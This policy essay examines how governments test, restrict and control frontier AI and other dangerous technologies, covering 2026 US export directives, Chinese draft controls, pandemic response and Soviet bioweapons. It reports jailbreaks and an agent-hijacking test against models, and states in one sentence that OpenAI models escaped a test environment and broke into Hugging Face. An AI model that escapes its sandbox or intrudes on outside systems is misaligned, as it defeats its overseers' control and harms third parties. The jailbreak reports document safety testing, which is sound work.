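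Both institutes can download open-weight models and test them as thoroughly as they like without the company's consent. CAISI did this in September 2025 with models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. When testers used a common trick for getting round safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. With a closed model, an institute that lacks the company's consent can only buy access like any customer and study the answers. It cannot examine unreleased models, the private reasoning behind an answer, or how the model behaves without its safeguards.

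Governments learn much more about AI models when the developers consent to testing. In 2025 OpenAI let CAISI probe ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found a way to hijack it that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. OpenAI also gave AISI versions of its models without some protections, so that testers could look for weaknesses in one layer of protection at a time. But companies can withdraw access or allow too little time for a proper test.

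The institutes are therefore freest to investigate models that nobody can recall, but they need permission to examine the unreleased models that a government could still stop. More staff would not remove the need for permission. The European Union has dealt with this problem through its AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents and access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

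### Public services that limit harm

A government that cannot stop a technology from spreading can still reduce the damage. Nigeria is not usually considered one of the world's most capable states, but it stopped an Ebola outbreak in 2014 after an infected traveller collapsed at Lagos airport. Officials moved staff from an emergency centre built for polio, traced 894 contacts and made about 18,500 visits to check them for fever. Twenty people fell ill and eight died, in a city of well over ten million. Nigeria also benefited from a doctor who refused to let the first patient leave her hospital, but its well-run polio programme made up for much weakness elsewhere in the state. The same methods would work less well against a disease that spreads through the air before people feel sick.

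Vaccination works against diseases that spread faster, though it takes longer to start. In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) modelled epidemics in 185 countries with and without vaccines, and estimated that vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in one year, even though the virus kept spreading throughout.

Security patches protect software much as vaccines protect people. In 2017 somebody leaked an NSA attack tool, which criminals or foreign agents could then copy freely. Microsoft had already released a patch that March, and the NHS's digital agency told hospitals to install it. Many had not done so by 12 May, when the WannaCry malware used the tool to spread around the world. It disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England and led to the cancellation of an estimated 19,000 appointments. Britain's National Audit Office concluded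 that basic precautions could have prevented the damage. The patch was free, so the failure was in getting hundreds of separate organisations to install it.

Emergency services help when prevention has failed. After Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, one nearby hospital received 640 patients in a day. Doctors had an antidote because Japanese hospitals stocked it for pesticide poisoning, and a physician who had treated victims of an earlier Aum attack called with advice. But the hospital did not decontaminate the patients before treating them, and many of its staff developed symptoms.

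### Did prepared countries do better against Covid-19?

In 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their readiness for an epidemic. The United States came first and Britain second, but both then suffered far more COVID-19 deaths than many countries with lower scores. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Thomas Bollyky, Joseph Dieleman and colleagues (2022) compared preparedness scores with infection rates and death rates among the infected in 177 countries up to September 2021. They adjusted infection rates for factors such as population density and altitude, and death rates for factors such as age. Neither the index nor a similar assessment by the World Health Organization was meaningfully associated with either rate.

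Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, and the richer ones among them also vaccinated more people. If the link is causal, raising trust between citizens to at least Denmark's level in every country would have cut infections worldwide by about 40 percent, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13 percent. The study cannot establish that trust was the cause, since trusting societies differ from others in many ways.

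Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. They used excess deaths, those above the normal number, because countries with poor records miss many Covid-19 deaths. After adjusting for age and national income, they found that countries with higher index scores had lower mortality. However, this result held only with one research institute's estimates of excess deaths, and not with those of the World Health Organization or *The Economist*.

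Broader studies of state capacity also have mixed results. Li-Lin Liang and colleagues (2020) compared 169 countries early in the pandemic and found that those with more effective governments had slightly fewer deaths per confirmed case, after adjusting for how much they tested. But Bollyky and colleagues (2023) compared US states and found that higher public health spending and more public health workers per person were not associated with fewer deaths. States with better access to good health care and more trust between people did tend to have fewer deaths.

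Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Counting the dead takes administrative capacity, so a weak state can look successful because it misses many deaths. Preparedness scores record which laboratories and plans a country has, but a government can leave a good plan unused. The evidence is too inconsistent to show that preparedness is useless, but it gives little reason to rely on a high score.

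### Will AI make governments more capable?

An inspectorate with too few agents for its caseload is an obvious place to use AI. Weiss and Lindop (2025), in *Leviathan meets the singularity*, argue that governments should redesign services around the technology instead of speeding up existing ones, but they offer no measured results. The available results are modest. In a British trial, 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found that staff wrote some documents faster but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately, and it found no robust evidence that the department became more productive. Both trials took place in late 2024 with much weaker models than today's, so they probably understate what AI can now do.

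Fraud detection looks more promising. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in cheque fraud in fiscal 2024, though it did not report how much it would have recovered without it. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites a field study of software that looked for fake companies in tax records. Inspectors confirmed that the companies it identified did not exist, but the tax department was slow to act because it had no clear procedure for following up.

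Software can compare Chinese and Malaysian customs records in seconds to find possible export violations, but agents at the US Bureau of Industry and Security already have more leads than they can pursue. AI would raise the bureau's capacity if it also shortened the work that follows a lead, such as translating invoices or tracing the owners of shell companies. Someone would still have to visit warehouses, and smugglers can use the same models to write convincing paperwork.

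### Money, law, skill and will

Some of these weaknesses are cheap to fix. According to figures Peters (2026) gave Congress in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, the BIS enforcement unit cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and brought in $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Hiring more agents would therefore probably pay for itself.

Hiring more agents would not remove the legal limits on the bureau. Peters complained that the maximum civil fine, usually twice the value of the sale, is too low to deter companies. American agents have no right to search a warehouse in Malaysia, and more funding would not give AISI or CAISI the power to demand an unreleased model. Congress or Parliament could change some of these rules, but only the Malaysian government can let foreign inspectors into Malaysia.

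Governments can increase an agency's funding faster than they can build its expertise. Funding for the US Bureau of Industry and Security roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the bureau had no long-term plan for the staff it needed. The bureau also has to compete with technology companies for engineers who understand chips.

Political will has probably made the biggest difference to the number of chips China can get. In early 2025 the new US administration told licensing officers to stop processing applications, and the pause lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That May the administration announced that it would not enforce a rule requiring licences worldwide, and it did not issue a replacement until November 2026. Meanwhile Chinese companies could legally rent chips in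 South-East Asian data centres. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the government also approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. That is almost twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in during 2024 and 2025. Even perfect enforcement would not have stopped these sales, because the government had approved them. Not all the approved chips were necessarily shipped, and Nvidia has since stopped the sales.

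## What happened when governments restricted advanced AI in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government cut off foreign access to two of the world's most capable models by writing to one company, which took them offline within hours. Access to models is easier to restrict than access to chips, because smugglers can hide chips, while most people use frontier models on computers that the developer controls.

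### The directive of 12 June

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Under the framework, developers could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners. The NSA director would use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones qualified. Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing of AI models.

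A week later Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of partners, for finding and fixing flaws in important software. On Friday 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it now needed a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either version. This applied even to its own foreign employees in the United States. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans.

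Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, had found a *jailbreak*, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Rozenshtein (2026) recounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models.

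Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same attack demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it published its comparison, and the government published no evidence. If the comparison is right, attackers could still use other models to get what the Amazon researchers had found after Fable 5 was switched off. Officials may have worried more about what the next jailbreak would let attackers do, since Anthropic itself rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at exploiting software flaws.

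Anthropic's engineers then met officials almost every day, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign staff and Anthropic's. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

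Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 went back only to American organisations that the government had approved. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was still limited to vetted partners in September. No licence rule required this limit by then, so it depended on Anthropic's caution and its cooperation with the government.

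### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without publishing a draft rule or waiting for public comments. It has often sent them to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

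Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, which applies to specified countries, covers goods or software that foreign military intelligence might obtain. The letter applied to British and Canadian users as fully as to Russian users.

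Both powers concern exports, but someone who uses Fable 5 from London receives only its answers. Under the *deemed export* rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A model's weights would probably qualify as technology because anyone who has them can run the model, but the weights never leave the developer's machines. The government could argue that an answer is itself technology if it contains information necessary to build a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. It could also argue that the risk of distillation makes giving access to the model equivalent to releasing the technology.

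Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds these arguments strained. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it. Its deemed-export rule also exempts object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The same reasoning should apply to distillation. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department could already regulate it.

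In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), members of the House asked the department whether it had followed the legally required consultation process. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As with the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged, the government relaxed the restriction before a court could make a final ruling. A future commerce secretary could therefore send another letter imposing the same restriction.

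In November the department claimed a related power. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the department's lawyers decided in the mid-2000s that it could not regulate remote computing. The new rule looks easier to defend than the June letter because it covers exports of physical goods, and the government has long attached conditions to how foreign buyers use such goods.

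### Approving OpenAI's customers

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. It said the government had asked it to start with a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials, and that this was not how it preferred to release models. Fortune (2026) reported that the government had approved these first customers. Specialists from CAISI, the US government's AI testing institute, examined GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released the model to the public on 9 July.

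The White House denied having approved anything. In Axios' July *Scoop* (2026), an official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the June order bars compulsory licensing. But Trump wrote only that one section of the order does not authorise licensing. That left the Commerce Department's export powers untouched, and the department used them ten days later. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had good reason to agree because a competitor had just lost its two best models overnight.

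Some observers thought the administration was punishing Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Hegseth encouraged this suspicion by celebrating the directive. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were also worried about hacking in general, but Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties rather than a request. Without the government's evidence, outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

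The framework that Trump had ordered was ready in August, but the White House did not publish it. Sources told Axios that it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either (August *Scoop*, 2026). A month later, companies still did not know who in the government would review their models. One source told Axios that officials in effect expected developers to recognize a frontier model when they built one (September *Scoop*, 2026).

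### What the restriction achieved

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. It might have agreed to much of this anyway, since it had worked with officials on testing for nearly two years and supported a legal power to block unsafe releases. Nobody has shown that the shutdown prevented an attack, though prevention would be hard to observe.

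The public had no access to Fable 5 for 18 days. For the first 14, America's allies and the organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their networks had no access to Mythos 5. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had defended Anthropic's contract terms, pointed out that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while keeping the best American models from Britain (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

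The shutdown also gave businesses a reason to consider open-weight models, which no government can switch off once a customer has downloaded them. Oren Michels, who runs a software company, told Dawn that a product becomes much less reliable if it depends on one frontier model. Dawn also reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June. Most of that period came before the directive, and Chinese models were already much cheaper, so the shutdown can explain only a small part of the fall. The shutdown's effect on customers' trust may last longer, but nobody has measured it.

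On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights). It scored near the top of industry tests at a far lower price than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Moonshot must have begun work on the model well before June, so the directive did not cause the release. The White House accused Moonshot of distilling one of Anthropic's models and, according to Fedasiuk, said that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. If both statements are true, American technology reached Moonshot through customer accounts and rented chips, which are harder to block than access to a single model.

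Kimi K3 still trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Although companies could switch to a Chinese model for cheap programming help, attackers could not yet download a model that matched Mythos 5's hacking abilities.

### The American debate over open weights

Kimi K3 revived efforts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists several measures that officials had already considered. Officials could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. They could add the models' developers to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. Or the NSA could advise against using the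 models. According to The Decoder, the White House preferred bans on particular models to a blanket ban.

On 27 July, technology companies opposed restrictions in an open letter that OpenAI and Google DeepMind later signed. Many of the signatories sell access to open models or build products on them. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile lobbying privately for limits on Chinese models, whose low prices hurt both companies. The administration backed off for the time being, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. By mid-October, the administration had put no Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, as Zhou (2026) notes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

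The administration's framework for testing models exempts open ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that officials seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition. In August, however, officials told companies they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Tests of open-weight models would have to come before publication to influence what a developer releases.

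The government still has some influence after a model is published. Many businesses use open models through cloud companies such as Microsoft and Google, which would obey an American ban. Federal agencies can refuse to buy products that contain a banned model. Developers can also make their next model harder to copy. In October, Anthropic stopped customers from editing the record of a conversation, which was a way to extract Claude's reasoning. These measures would reduce Chinese companies' sales and perhaps slow their progress, but they would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded the weights and could rent a server abroad. A ban on hosting therefore makes more sense as protection against spying or dependence on China than against misuse.

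Just Security's essay proposes testing every model, American or Chinese, for whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and whether humans could lose control of it. Only models that pass would be allowed on the American market. This would treat both countries' companies alike and give Chinese developers a reason to add safeguards. However, users can often remove safeguards from open-weight models, so a fair test would have to examine these models with their safeguards removed, and it may be that few highly capable ones would pass.

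A ban on publishing or downloading weights would also raise First Amendment questions. American courts have treated source code as speech, but weights are harder to classify because people cannot read them the way they read source code. A defender of publication could answer that scientists study weights and share them to communicate results. Americans also have some right to receive information from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it.

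The Court was more willing to defer to the government in January 2025, when it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the American market. It cited the risk that China would collect data on millions of Americans. That reasoning could support a ban on a chatbot that runs on Chinese servers. It applies less well to a downloaded model, because the developer cannot see what people do with it on their own computers. Congress has also forbidden the president to use emergency sanctions powers against "informational materials", which arguably include published weights. A narrow ban on a model that testers had shown to be dangerous would be easier to defend in court than a ban on every Chinese model.

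### China's draft controls

China's president, Xi Jinping, has supported both openness and control. In October 2023 he announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for making AI technology public under open-source terms and keeping AI under human control. In April 2025 he told the Communist Party's leaders that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. Publishing their models' weights helped Chinese companies win foreign users' trust while they were behind the leading American companies.

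On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its list of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a large model would need a licence if it met any of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ basic arithmetic operations to train it. No released Chinese model had reached this level, and the largest had used about a fifth of it.
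- It has at least two trillion parameters. Four Chinese models did, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks among the world's ten best on a major public evaluation, which could measure overall performance, a specialised skill or even how often people use it.

The last condition is so broad that officials could apply it to almost any successful model. But the draft exempts technology that is already public, so Kimi K3's weights would remain free to download. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that later open-source releases would go through a simpler licensing process. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot published its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less than three weeks after the announcement, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

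The Chinese government put one part of the policy into effect immediately, requiring exporters to register any transfer of the listed technologies, including those already under way. ChinaTalk thinks officials want to collect data before they decide what to license, and to stop foreigners from buying Chinese AI companies. The government had earlier reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Under the new rules, such a sale would need an export licence. The public consultation on the draft ended on 15 November.

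The American and Chinese governments chose nearly opposite targets.

| Measure | Legal force | Use of a model over the internet | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive, June | Binding on Anthropic | Licence for every foreign user | Not covered |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June | Government request | Approved customers only at first | Not covered |
| US framework, August | Voluntary | Early access for government testers | Exempt |
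| Chinese draft, October | Registration binding now, licences once final | Exempt | Existing releases exempt, later ones licensed above the thresholds |

Some of this difference arises because the two governments have different worries. American officials worried about what foreign users could do with Fable 5, so they restricted its use. Chinese officials mainly want to protect the technology inside the models, which a company gives away when it publishes the weights but not when it sells the model's answers. Security also plays a part, since the draft covers hacking abilities and sensitive training data. If China did license its best models strictly, foreigners would lose their main source of free models near the frontier. American chokepoints would then last longer, but the Chinese government would decide who could have China's best models.

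### The withheld cryptographic findings

In December, two companies restricted their discoveries themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), that they had separately used unreleased models to find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both will move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

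Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same change. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery is real and concerns algorithms now in use. The confirmation matters because the companies are keeping the result secret, so nobody else can check it.

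The NSA struggled to get such cooperation from private cryptographers in the 1970s, but this time the companies went to the government voluntarily. Their reason for secrecy is also easier to accept than a general wish to keep cryptography from the public, because the companies could publish once engineers replace the weak algorithms. Software researchers do the same when they report a flaw privately and wait for a patch.

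This secrecy probably cannot last long. If two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third may too, and every rival now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. The secrecy will protect the public only if banks, hospitals and governments change their systems before another developer finds the weaknesses, and hospitals were slow to install even the free patch against WannaCry. In the meantime, any intelligence agency that learns the details could use them to read other countries' messages.

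### Proposals for law and international control

Almost everyone in the June dispute wanted clearer rules. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model's release if outside assessors found the risk unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set the standards if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off.

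One proposal would give the government power over models already in use. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, responded with the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the federal cybersecurity agency order frontier developers to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that solving the problem would not be this simple. Such a switch would also not affect weights that other people had already downloaded.

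Amodei proposed acting earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and to let the government block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training would apply before anyone could steal, publish or distil the model, when it is easiest to contain. But officials would have to judge the danger of a model that does not exist yet, which requires expertise that few of them have. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company wants rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford. That suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic could pay for compliance more easily than a start-up.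 It would be weaker if the law applied only to the few companies that can afford frontier training.

An American law would not bind Moonshot, so several leaders have called for international rules. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, with independent checks and disclosure of risks.

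The most concrete agreement so far is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and warnings to one another about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google and Meta did not. Neither did the United States or China, whose companies build nearly all the models such an agreement would need to cover.

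## What are the dangers of closed state control?

Most of the laws and agreements that politicians and companies proposed in 2026 would give governments more power over advanced AI. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs both a capable state and a society able to restrain it. They plot the state's power against society's power, meaning people's ability to organise, protest, sue and vote. They call a state that is far too weak to protect people from gangs, clans or warlords an "absent Leviathan", and one that is far too strong a "despotic Leviathan". Free countries lie in a corridor between the two, where state and society are both strong and each has to keep up with the other.

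In Mann's terms, a state can have great infrastructural power and remain free as long as its citizens can limit its despotic power. The theory is easier to illustrate than to test, because observers often can't tell that a country has left the corridor until its people have lost their freedom.

### Two ways out of the corridor

Bullock and colleagues apply this idea to artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. If governments use it to watch and control people, society could slide towards the despotic Leviathan. If private groups adopt it faster than governments do, the state could lose its authority and become an absent Leviathan. Bullock and colleagues describe three ways AI could change the balance.

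One danger is that AI could replace the judgement of individual officials. Legislators write many laws on the assumption that officials will overlook trivial offences. In 2022, Tesla had to recall driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. The police could never make every driver come to a full stop, but AI that watches every camera could. An official can also refuse a cruel order, and a court can punish one who obeys it, but nobody can punish software in the same way.

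AI could also change the structure of government agencies. In a traditional welfare office, thousands of officials each decide cases. In a *system-level bureaucracy*, as scholars of public administration call it, central software decides the cases, so the few people who control the software control the agency.

The last channel is how citizens tell the government what they want. Researchers have experimented with "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could express each person's views on far more questions than that person has time to study. But whoever trains the twins could bias them, and a government might then receive its own opinions instead of its citizens'.

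Bullock and colleagues describe possibilities rather than measured effects, and each channel could also make people freer. For example, America's tax agency audits many poor families because its crude software can handle their simple returns, and better AI could judge them more fairly. In each case, the effect depends partly on who has access to the technology. If the state keeps the best AI for itself, it gains an advantage over the society that is supposed to restrain it.

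### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Closure may also leave a dangerous technology with the organisation most able to misuse it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing and possessing biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official records, while it secretly expanded its own weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments learned its true scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

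*A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reports that the United States and Britain stopped developing anthrax weapons in the 1960s, while the Soviet Union continued for at least another 20 years. Soviet and later Russian scientists also made a vaccine strain of anthrax resistant to penicillin, tetracycline and several other antibiotics, which they said would let doctors give patients a live vaccine and antibiotics together. In another project, they added genes from a related bacterium and produced a strain that could overcome the standard vaccine in animals. Both projects had a plausible medical or scientific purpose, which makes such work hard for outsiders to judge.

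A state ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and no private group has come close to matching it. Despite its wealth and laboratories, Aum Shinrikyo sprayed a harmless vaccine strain. A policy aimed only at terrorists would therefore have missed the state programme.

The Soviet case is better evidence for inspecting governments as well as private laboratories than for letting anyone own anthrax. The Biological Weapons Convention's main weakness was that it had no inspectors, unlike the later treaty on chemical weapons. Inspection is difficult in biology because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, and Western inspectors never entered Russia's military biological laboratories.

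### How the Sverdlovsk leak came to light

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a Soviet city of 1.2 million people, and killed at least 66 people. According to local accounts cited by Sahl and colleagues, a fault in the safety filters during routine maintenance caused the release.

The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. In a 1988 presentation in the United States, two Soviet doctors reported 96 cases and 64 deaths, and said that all the deaths were from the intestinal form of the disease. The American biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found this account plausible but wanted more evidence. They did not reach the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

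In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) reconstructed the event even though the KGB, the Soviet secret police, had confiscated the hospital records. They obtained a list of 68 people who had died, which the Russian government was using to compensate families. They checked it against gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with relatives, and removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax. They then worked out where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April.

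Meselson and colleagues placed 60 of the 66 patients in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the laboratory. Most of the 60 lived or worked there, but five lived and worked elsewhere and had attended classes for army reservists, which began on 2 April, at a base inside the strip. Farther along the same line, livestock died of anthrax in six villages, one of them 50 kilometres away. Weather records from the city's airport showed that between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April, which fixed the date of exposure. Contaminated meat could not explain why the cases lay downwind of the laboratory.

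Secrecy probably increased the death toll. Officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, put up posters about sick animals and had stray dogs shot. Doctors confirmed anthrax only on 11 April. The military did not tell the local health authorities what they were facing, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* notes that the authorities might have saved more people if they had known. At least 26 of the dead fell ill on or after 12 April, ten days or more after the leak, according to the dates that Meselson and colleagues list. Early antibiotics could have protected many of them. However, it is unclear how soon the laboratory's commanders knew of the leak.

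A defender of closure can reply that the closed society was to blame rather than the closed technology. In March 1968, thousands of sheep died near the US Army's Dugway testing ground in Utah. The army at first denied responsibility, but within about a week a senator released a Pentagon document showing that it had tested nerve agent there just before the deaths. Congress restricted open-air tests the following year. The technology was as closed as the Soviet one, but a legislature and a free press could expose the accident. This reply is persuasive for accidents that leave visible victims, but an AI accident inside a classified laboratory might not leave any.

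### When surveillance reaches dissidents

The American economist Bryan Caplan fears that people will accept tyranny as protection against some other disaster. In a passage reprinted by Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He warned that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could become the excuse for a world government. *Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that he worries about widespread surveillance for the same reason.

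States can often use the same tools to protect the public and to suppress dissent. A device like the tag in Bostrom's Panopticon, which could spot someone preparing a virus, could also record who attends an opposition meeting. China's Covid-19 health codes, which turned red to keep infected people from travelling, show how easily officials can repurpose a tool. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to 1,317 customers of rural banks, some of whom had planned to protest over their frozen savings. The public found out, and the authorities punished five officials.

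Caplan admits that his 5 percent is a guess. 80,000 Hours put the risk of lasting totalitarianism below 1 percent over roughly the next century, but that estimate covers a much shorter period than his and is no more reliable.

The best reply to Caplan is that governments can often monitor materials instead of people. A company can screen DNA orders without learning its customers' politics, and a chip can report its location without recording what its owner says. This reply fails once a dangerous capability needs only ordinary equipment. Even then, doing nothing might not protect liberty, since a frightened public could demand far harsher surveillance after an attack than it would have accepted before.

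### Could a government use AI to keep control of AI?

Leicht expects the American government to take control of frontier AI gradually, mostly for sincere reasons. At first it has few legal powers, so officials ask to be involved and developers agree for fear of something worse. Officials then tighten purchasing rules and pressure the cloud companies that host open models. Once the NSA sees new models before their release, it can delay one by taking longer to test it. Eventually a president could use export law and the Defense Production Act to turn a private laboratory into something close to a government body.

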